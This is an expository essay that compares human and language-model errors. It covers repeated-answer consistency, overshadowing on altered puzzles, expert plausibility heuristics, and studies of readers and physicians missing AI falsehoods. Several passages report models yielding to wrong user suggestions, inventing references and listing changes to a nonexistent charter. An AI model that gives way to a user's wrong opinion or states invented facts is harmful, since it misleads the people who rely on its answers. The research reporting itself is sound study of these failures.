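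Experts' judgements are inconsistent too. In a study Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported in 2007, seven experienced software professionals estimated how long 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice over three months. An expert's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, roughly the difference between 10 hours and 17.

People also repeat many of their errors. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 70 people questions about everyday situations and asked some of the questions again later in the session. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. The odds of a wrong second answer were about 3.8 times as high after a wrong first answer as after a right one. For example, if someone who was right the first time had a 20% chance of being wrong the second time, someone who was wrong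 the first time would have a 49% chance.

Human error is therefore partly random and partly stable, as model error is. None of these experiments compared people's repeated answers with a model's on the same questions, so they don't show which is more consistent. Such a comparison would need to account for memory, because people may remember their first answer, while a model on a separate run doesn't have access to its earlier one.

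### Sources, doubts, commitments and stakes

A person who gives a date can often say where they learned it. Pretraining doesn't record which document changed which parameter, so a model that answers without searching can't look up where its information came from. If it names a source, it generates the name in the same way as the date. People and models therefore store information differently, but the effect of this difference on accuracy is mostly debatable. Human memory for sources is unreliable, as the word lists show, and a model with web search can at least cite a page it has retrieved.

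A second proposed difference is the sense of not knowing. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, write that people assess their own expertise before they claim to know something and that language models don't. The claim, stated this strongly, conflicts with experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that changing a model's internal confidence signal changed how often it declined to answer. People can also be confident and wrong, as when patients confabulate or healthy people recognise words they never saw. Researchers have measured how well people and models judge what they know, and the results suggest that both have this ability but differ in how reliable it is.

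People also keep commitments over time. A doctor who recommended one treatment on Monday will usually remember it on Tuesday and feel obliged to explain any change of mind. A model has no access to the answers it gave other users, and often none to those it gave the same user in earlier conversations.

A wrong suggestion in the prompt can change a model's answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) added an incorrect opinion from the user to a set of probability problems. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% on average, and a wrong answer with an argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. When the argument came from another model's failed attempt, accuracy fell by 34%, which would take a score of 60% down to about 40%.

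Those experiments measured how easily models are misled, but they had no human participants, and bad advice can sway people too. The models also hadn't given an answer before they saw the suggestion, so the experiments didn't test whether they would abandon one. Queen and Zou found that recent models no longer tend to give up a correct answer when a user challenges it. It is plausible that people hold to their commitments more firmly than models do across separate conversations, but these studies don't test that.

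The last of these differences is that people have a stake in being right. A doctor who invents a dose may harm a patient and lose a licence, while a model that does so suffers no comparable loss. This difference concerns motive and responsibility, and no experiment here measures its effect on error. A stake doesn't always encourage honesty, since students bluff in exams to get better marks.

### Which questions people and models get wrong

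The pattern of errors is easier to measure. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one scenario, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder, and the intended answer is "colder" because the soup isn't on the stove.

People averaged 71% accuracy and Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, averaged 61%, but both tended to struggle with the same kinds of question. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the model's preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Both did worse when asked about someone north of a painting than about someone north of a city, although the geometry is the same. The correlation was weaker, at 0.40, among scenarios that differed only in an incidental detail.

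Such details can greatly affect people's answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. The people asked about stew may have assumed that the stove was mentioned because it was heating the stew. That inference is sensible in ordinary conversation, but here it led to an answer that counted as wrong.

The more accurate models resembled people less in their errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both avoided many of the mistakes that people made. Language models therefore do not always make the same errors as people, and improving a model's accuracy can make it a worse guide to what people find difficult.

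### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne looked for a question that people and models would answer differently. They started from the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant may now switch to box B. Box A still has a one-third chance of containing the car, so switching wins it two-thirds of the time.

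In one version of the Monty Hall problem, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. The prompt doesn't mention that a goat might now be worth more than a car. If it is, the contestant should stay with box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing a goat, compared with one-third for box B. Taking the goat already visible in box C would be better still, if the rules allow it.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne put this question to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. They also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and excluded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The remaining ten all mentioned that the goat might be worth more.

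The human replies varied more than this summary suggests. Six people advised staying with box A, although two of them wrongly thought that the remaining boxes had equal odds. One chose the goat in box C, and three said the answer depended on what the contestant wanted. The people were better than the models at noticing the changed circumstances, but they weren't consistently better at probability.

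The study is small, and its 20 models came from only ten companies, so they were not independent tests. Explaining the original puzzle first may also have led people to look for what had changed. But these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. Even if all four excluded people had ignored the goat's value, 10 of 14 people would still have considered it, compared with none of the 20 models.

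It is less clear that the models made an error, because switching is correct if the contestant wants the car, as in the original game. People assumed that the apocalypse was in the question for a reason, much as they may have assumed that the stove was heating the stew. That assumption helped them in one experiment and hurt them in the other. The Monty Hall comparison is good evidence that people and models interpreted an unusual question differently, but weaker evidence that they reason differently in general.

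### When a familiar answer takes over

Collins and Thorne suggest two explanations for such failures. Too little may have been written about a new question for a model to learn the answer. A model may also miss a small change to a familiar question because so much has been written about the original that its standard answer overwhelms the change, which they call overshadowing. In one of their examples, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope would be alive a day later. That is the standard answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

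They accept that either too little discussion or too much could explain a failure on the apocalypse prompt, so their theory is hard to test with that prompt alone.

The term comes from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that models can combine true statements into a false one even when all their training data are true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), a follow-up by members of the same group, measured the effect by training models on artificial data. The data contained m examples of a common pattern and n examples of a rarer one, which shared many tokens. An error meant giving the common pattern's answer to a prompt that required the rare one.

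They divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly recalled the common pattern. The result, R, followed the rule

R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is m/n, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. R also rose with model size. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, however, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

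More recent models also fail to use facts they can state. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell to 0.2%.

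Run-to-run instability could account for some of this gap. The wrong scientist's fame does not explain the errors, which were less common in all eight model settings when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a person and a particular award or institution matters more, but they could not inspect the training data to check.

People are not immune to overshadowing either. In the trick question about Moses and the ark, the familiar story overrides the wrong name.

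### Whether models have caught up

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse puzzle differently "in a year or two", once people had published and discussed it. They cite a 2023 example in which the statistician Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later models answered correctly, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or to corrections by developers rather than to better reasoning.

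One of their tests fits that explanation poorly. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, so the contestant could work out where the goats were. ChatGPT handled this version well, although it presumably had little or no discussion of it to draw on. Collins and Thorne concede that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

Their paper was accepted in February 2026, so the forecast period has not ended, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the apocalypse test. The closest later evidence comes from another Monty Hall variant in Avena and colleagues' June 2026 study. The contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep, which is behind one of three doors. The other two hide an ordinary sheep and a car, and the host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another and reveals the ordinary sheep.

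The correct answer is to stay. If the contestant has chosen the golden sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary sheep. If the contestant has chosen the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. If the contestant has chosen the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it. The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, and staying wins the golden sheep two-thirds of the time. Several models nevertheless gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

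Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, each with one model that used step-by-step reasoning and one that didn't. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook problems but 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive set. Newer models have since appeared, but as of mid-2026 a model with a strong record in mathematics could still get an altered puzzle wrong.

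There is also good evidence that models have improved on puzzles they hadn't seen. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small changes to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must say whether all the chameleons can become the same colour. They can't, but proving this takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons.

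| Model | 97 famous puzzles | 97 easy versions | 64 easy versions | Same 64 in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

All four models did worse on the easy versions than on the famous puzzles, and better when the setting was unfamiliar, as expected if overshadowing were the cause. But o3 had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o on puzzles that the researchers newly altered, so online discussion of those changes is unlikely to explain the improvement.

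In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, got 59.7% right, and GPT-4o got 29.5%. Collins and Thorne are probably right that public discussion fixes some well-known failures, and they accept that changes to the models themselves can help. But these results suggest that such changes matter more than Collins and Thorne's main argument allows.

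### A difference in kind or in degree

Collins and Thorne favour the view that model error differs in kind from human error. In their view, models reproduce what people have written, while human experts acquire judgement by taking part in a community. Studdiford and Lupyan see the difference as one of degree, at least for everyday reasoning. They argue that people and models both match a situation to familiar patterns, so both make errors when an unimportant detail changes the pattern.

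Evidence about the cause came from disabling attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Disabling the heads most sensitive to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, made the model's answers much less like people's. Disabling those most sensitive to the structure of the problem had less effect. This is good evidence about why the models resembled people, but only indirect evidence about human reasoning, because two systems can make similar errors for different reasons.

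On the evidence so far, model errors seem to differ from human errors more in degree than in kind. People also invent memories, contradict themselves and miss altered details, and models that reason at length have become less prone to some of these mistakes. Arguments for a difference in kind are based more on how people learn, what they can remember of their sources and what they stand to lose. Those differences may well be important, but researchers have done much less to measure their effect on error.

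Shared errors matter in practice whichever view is right. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, another person's guess was more useful than a second guess from the same person, because different people tend to make different mistakes. All 20 models gave the same answer to the apocalypse puzzle, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that many errors recurred across models from different developers. A second model may therefore be a poor substitute for a second person, although people can also nearly all make the same mistake, as they did on the stew question.

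## Field and laboratory studies of how experts reject implausible claims

Experts often reject a claim without fully checking it. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual motion machine will usually throw them away without looking for the faulty equation. A plausibility heuristic is the quick rule or learned sense behind such a decision. It could help people catch a chatbot's false statements, but most research on it concerns claims made by people.

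### A fringe paper on gravitational waves

In late 2010, a physicist sent the sociologist Harry Collins a paper arguing that instruments such as LIGO could not detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. These instruments send laser light through a vacuum, and according to the paper, the effect would appear only if the light travelled through a material. If the paper was correct, a billion-dollar scientific programme could never succeed. Collins had been studying the physicists in that programme since 1972.

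In *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, Collins (2014) used the paper to study how experts treat such work, and gave its author the pseudonym John Clapham. Clapham worked in the physics department of an established university, and a physics journal had published his paper. It also looked professional, and one gravitational-wave physicist commented, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

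In an earlier version of the study, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* (2011), Collins says he emailed the paper to 12 scientists in the field and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied. None planned to study it further, and only two intended to ask anyone else's opinion. None had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two knew the journal, which they described as an outlet for papers that couldn't pass normal peer review.

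Collins compiled eight reasons for ignoring the paper. According to Collins and Thorne, the first comes from Collins's own understanding of how science works and the other seven from the respondents. Collins also considered which of the reasons he could have used himself, as someone who knew this field well but was not a physicist:

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Origin | Could Collins have used it? |
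|---|---|---|
| Scientific training directs attention to some publications and away from others | Collins | No |
| Subtle aspects of the paper's style | Respondents | No |
| Never heard of the journal | Respondents | No |
| Never heard of the author | Respondents | No |
| Never seen this paper or similar ones by the author | Respondents | No |
| The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Respondents | No |
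| The journal and paper rely on a small circle of authors who cite themselves and each other | Respondents | Perhaps |
| It is a typical attack on relativity, and such attacks are past their "sell-by date" | Respondents | Yes |

Collins had never heard of the journal either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he didn't know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of. Four respondents mentioned the citations, but that reason is hard to turn into a rule. One of them pointed out that Collins cited himself in his own paper about as often as Clapham did. Even a physicist may not notice a problem, since an experienced one from another field searched for Clapham online and found no obvious warning signs.

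Only one respondent rejected the paper on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted calculations he had done years before. Collins objects that those calculations relied on assumptions Clapham was challenging. But the replies contained more physics than the list of reasons suggests. One respondent wrote that Clapham ignored many experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction. A couple of others noted that the effects, if real, would have shown up in many other experiments. Collins counts these remarks under the "sell-by date" reason, but they are also good arguments that the paper was wrong.

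The survey is very small, but Collins argues that members of such a close community share a common view, so each can represent the others. He adds that the tone of the replies was clear after the first two or so. That is reasonable evidence of a shared attitude, but a sample this small can miss a minority. If a quarter of the field had been willing to study the paper, a random sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

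A bigger weakness is that Collins sent only one paper. He didn't include a sound paper by an unknown author in an unknown journal, so the survey can't show whether the physicists would have treated one differently. They were right about Clapham's conclusion, since LIGO's light was still travelling through a vacuum when it detected gravitational waves in September 2015.

The respondents knew that they might be wrong. "And yes, I know about the risk in missing an unknown Einstein," one wrote. Another accepted that Clapham might have had a grand insight, but thought that finding out would take an enormous effort. Time was short even for good work, and one scientist had a folder of about 800 papers downloaded but not yet read.

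### Checks that experts have written down

Other heuristics are easier to write down. Dimensional analysis checks that the units in a claim are consistent. An order-of-magnitude estimate checks whether a number is roughly the right size, often to the nearest power of ten. Conservation laws rule out processes that create something from nothing, such as a machine that produces more energy than it receives.

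Dimensional analysis quickly reveals an error in the claim "A 10-kilogram weight raised two metres stores 200 watts, enough to run a 10-watt lamp all night." A raised weight stores energy, measured in joules, whereas watts measure how fast something uses energy, in joules per second. This could just be a slip, though. With "joules" instead of "watts", the first half of the claim is about right, because 10 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 2 m = 196 joules.

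The second half is still false, by conservation of energy. The lamp uses 10 joules per second, so 196 joules would run it for about 20 seconds. An eight-hour night needs 288,000 joules, about 1,500 times as much, so the weight would have to be about 15 tonnes. The gap is so large that the conclusion would be the same if the lamp used 8 watts or 12.

These checks work regardless of who makes the claim, but they apply only to claims about quantities. They can't detect an invented court case, or a wrong birthday that is as physically possible as the right one.

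Mathematicians have their own lists of warning signs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published one in January 2008 as *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. He wanted to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. Unlike Collins's physicists, he ignored who had written the paper, to avoid elitism.

Four of his signs concern presentation: the paper isn't written in TeX (the standard typesetting software in mathematics), doesn't build on earlier work, spends a lot of space on textbook material, and dwells on the result's practical or philosophical importance. Another four concern the logic: the authors misunderstand the question, their argument would prove something much stronger and perhaps false, it conflicts with a known impossibility result that they don't mention, and a "proof" in the abstract has become "seems to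 work" by the end. The last two are that the paper goes straight into technicalities without presenting a new idea, and that its methods seem too weak for the problem.

One particularly useful sign of a wrong argument is that it proves too much, meaning that it would also prove something known to be false. A reader can then reject it without finding the faulty step. For example, the 3SAT problem asks whether a set of conditions can all be met, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold. Someone might argue that 3SAT takes exponential time because there are exponentially many combinations to rule out. That argument must be wrong, because it would also apply to 2SAT, which has two statements in each condition and which computers can solve quickly.

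Aaronson wrote the list after people asked him about a paper claiming a fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure. He had doubted the paper without reading it, while three commenters on his blog thought it looked good. The paper contained an error, and its author retracted it.

Applying a written list of signs still requires judgement. Aaronson describes the last sign, that the methods seem too weak, as the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. One commenter argued that a famous correct paper, which proved that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, failed this check and two others. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it before. They used the same list but disagreed about whether the paper passed, so some of the expertise is not in the list.

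Nobody seems to have measured how accurate the signs are. Aaronson estimates that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but he gives no data, and a chatbot that can write TeX would pass it easily. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) presents such tests as an initial screen, and Aaronson warns that a paper can fail some of the signs and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. He also dismissed the idea that authors could avoid the problem by writing proofs that a computer can check. Writing such proofs has since become much more practical, but it doesn't help with most claims outside mathematics.

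### How people monitor what others tell them

Collins's respondents judged both the source and the content of a claim, while Aaronson tried to judge only the content. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that everyone judges both. They use "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

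A listener judges a source by considering whether the speaker is competent and means well, and judges the content by comparing it with existing beliefs. If you believe Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because you know that medical training takes many years.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that this check takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. But the check uses only a small part of what a person knows, so a false claim could get through if the contradicting fact doesn't come to mind. This may be why the trick question about Moses and the ark fools people who know the story.

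Some psychologists think people initially believe what they hear and question it afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read sentences that supposedly explained words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal then indicated whether each sentence was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true.

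Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences that would matter more if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father". Participants did not automatically accept these sentences. The result suggests that people are more vigilant when a falsehood would have consequences, and that they may miss errors in details they don't care about.

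The broader theory is less certain, and Sperber and colleagues describe several of their own assumptions as speculative. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputes its account of why communication is reliable. Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on guard. Even if that is true of people, it may not apply to a chatbot, which has no reputation of its own to protect, although its developer does.

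### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expertise. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back relevant information from memory.

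This kind of intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one.

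Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions, because infection has real early signs and nurses see many babies and soon learn which ones were ill. In one study, experienced nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

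Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions for reliable expert judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large-scale history is too complex to predict so far ahead, so more practice would not help.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, which would have made him more confident.

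Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A good physicist may therefore not be good at choosing which strange papers to ignore.

Kahneman and Klein don't discuss fringe papers, but their conditions suggest a problem with dismissing such papers unread. A physicist who finds an error in a paper gets useful feedback, but one who ignores the paper usually never learns whether it was right. If everyone else ignores it too, it will have no influence, which makes it look as if they were right to ignore it. Mathematics is better because, as Aaronson notes, the truth comes out "sooner or later", though that can still be too late to teach anyone much.

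An advantage of written rules is that people can apply them the same way every time. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that reproduced how they weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the clinicians' inconsistency. However, the method worked because the evidence was already numerical, and nobody has such a formula for how original a proof is.

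### What a strict filter saves and loses

Even a good heuristic rejects some correct ideas. Suppose an expert receives 1,000 papers, of which 5 are sound, and uses a heuristic that rejects 98% of the unsound papers and 20% of the sound ones. The heuristic rejects about 975 unsound papers and one sound one. That leaves about 24 papers to read, of which 4 are sound, so the proportion of sound papers rises from one in 200 to one in six.

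If a full reading takes a day, reading all 1,000 papers would take 1,000 working days. With a ten-minute screen, the expert would spend about 21 eight-hour days screening and 24 reading the papers that pass. However, the screen would reject one of the five sound papers, which could be the most important one.

The expert would probably not notice that the heuristic sometimes rejects sound papers. Only about 1 in 976 rejections is a mistake, so an expert who screened 100 papers a year would wrongly reject a sound one about once a decade. The share of correct decisions is also a poor measure of the heuristic. It makes the right decision on about 979 of 1,000 papers, while an expert who rejected everything would make the right decision on about 995 but find none of the sound papers.

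The same heuristic does much more harm when more of the papers are sound:

| | 5 of 1,000 papers are sound | 500 of 1,000 papers are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Papers left to read | 24 | 410 |
| Sound papers kept | 4 | 400 |
| Sound papers lost | 1 | 100 |
| Share of rejected papers that are sound | 0.1% | 17% |

A habit that works well for judging unsolicited attacks on relativity could therefore work badly for judging ordinary research, or answers from a chatbot that is usually right.

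A second expert might recover some of the lost papers. If the two experts made independent mistakes and read every paper that either kept, they would read about 44 papers and lose only 4% of the sound ones. But experts with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Collins defended his small sample by arguing that the physicists shared a common view. If so, when one of them ignored a sound paper, the others probably would too.

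In July 2014, the retired German statistician Thomas Royen proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, a conjecture from the 1950s that leading experts had failed to prove for decades. Roughly, it states that if a dart is thrown at two overlapping shapes with the same centre, the chance of hitting both is at least the chance of hitting one multiplied by the chance of hitting the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017), the response to the proof was underwhelming. IFLScience reports that Royen had typed it in Microsoft Word, so it showed the first of Aaronson's signs of a wrong proof. He was also little known, which was one of the reasons Collins's physicists gave for ignoring Clapham. Experts seem to have overlooked his proof rather than found fault with it.

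Experts have also rejected correct ideas after examining them. In 1912, the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move them. Jeffreys was right about the forces, but his calculation ruled out only Wegener's explanation, not the movement itself. The continents do move, for other reasons, and most geologists accepted this in the 1960s. The calculation about the lamp is stronger because conservation of energy rules out the result whatever the proposed mechanism.

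An incorrect claim can be worth attention too. The search for gravitational waves grew out of the physicist Joseph Weber's claims to have detected them, which other physicists eventually rejected. Because of Weber's reputation, physicists later gave serious consideration to two of his other unorthodox ideas, but they ignored a paper he published in 1996.

These cases can't show how often experts reject good work. Royen and Wegener are known because others eventually recognised that they were right. Nobody can count the sound papers that were ignored and never rediscovered, so the 20% loss in the example could be far too high or far too low.

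## Reader studies and court records of undetected falsehoods

The physicists who ignored Clapham's paper judged it partly by its style, its journal and its unknown author. A chatbot's answer comes without a journal or a scientific reputation, and its style is nearly always competent, so readers have to judge it mostly by its content. Experiments and court records suggest that readers, including experts, often miss false statements.

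### Why fluent text gives little warning

When a person writes well about a subject, that is some evidence of knowledge, because learning to write like a specialist usually takes years in the field. If, for example, 90% of sound papers are well written but only 30% of unsound ones are, good writing triples the odds that a paper is sound. But if a model writes its true and false answers equally well, good writing does not change the odds that an answer is true.

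Vagueness doesn't help readers much in spotting false claims either, because a model can state an invented birthday as precisely as a real one. Hesitation would be a more useful sign, but most benchmarks discourage models from expressing it.

Invented references can look more respectable than real ones. In the audit of references in scientific papers, Yin also found that the non-existent ones disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent, so a reader who distrusts unknown authors would see nothing wrong with them.

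### Guessing who wrote a text

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested whether people could recognise machine-written text, in experiments run before ChatGPT's release. In total, 4,600 people read personal profiles for job applications, dating sites and holiday lets, and judged which ones a language model had written. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback on each judgement helped.

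The participants were not guessing at random. They used some of the same cues, and some of those cues pointed the wrong way:

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that people judged it machine-written | Change in the odds that it was machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |

Separate readers marked nonsense and repetition in the profiles. A simple rule using only those marks would have correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a profile 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues also selected machine-written profiles with features that people associate with human authors. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be written by people, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

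Recognising a machine's writing is a different task from recognising a falsehood. Both machines and people can write accurate or false profiles, and anyone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer. The experiments still give reason to be cautious about intuition, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition include reliable cues as well as quick feedback, and feedback alone did not help participants.

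### What readers think a model knows

A more direct test is to show people a model's answers and ask how likely each one is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each person saw 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Those who rated the short trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

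The researchers compared the readers' ratings with the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The scores below are AUROC values, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model and type of question | Readers | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

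The gap is probably somewhat smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which makes that confidence easier to use as a guide. Even so, the readers scored poorly.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers were less confident when an explanation included a phrase such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between the readers' confidence and the model's narrowed. Expressions of doubt are therefore useful if they appear where the answer is more likely to be wrong.

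Withholding the answers a model is less confident in would not solve the problem, because a model's confidence is an imperfect guide too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual score for confidence on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them correct, users would receive fewer than 38 correct answers and about two wrong ones.

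More education does not necessarily help people notice errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts. The last six prompts contained traps, such as a question about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

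The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. They also disagreed. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, one evaluator gave the lowest score for relevance, another a middling score, and the third the highest.

The study is too small to yield a detection rate, and the evaluators belonged to the research team. Their oversights are more striking because they knew the purpose of the experiment, but they specialised in communication technology rather than the laws, transport and public events that the prompts asked about.

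### Doctors who check a model's work

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

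If those ranges describe the individual drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in or only partly fixed it. The physicians who edited the drafts had evidently put in some effort, so a lack of effort can't fully explain the missed errors. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. Four errors are too few to estimate how often doctors miss errors in general, but the study is good evidence that a doctor's approval is a weak safeguard.

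Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which AI-trained doctors worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which they were free to ignore. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, gives the average scores as 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 11.6-point difference across all six cases means a drop of about 23 points on those three.

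Doctors did better in a study of emergency department discharge notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. This is a single error, but it was a concrete claim that a physician could check against the patient's actual treatment.

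Doctors can also catch ordinary errors when they already know the facts. Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests in these drafts. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug can spot a wrong dose that might look reasonable to another doctor. However, a study of edits can't count the errors that clinicians overlooked.

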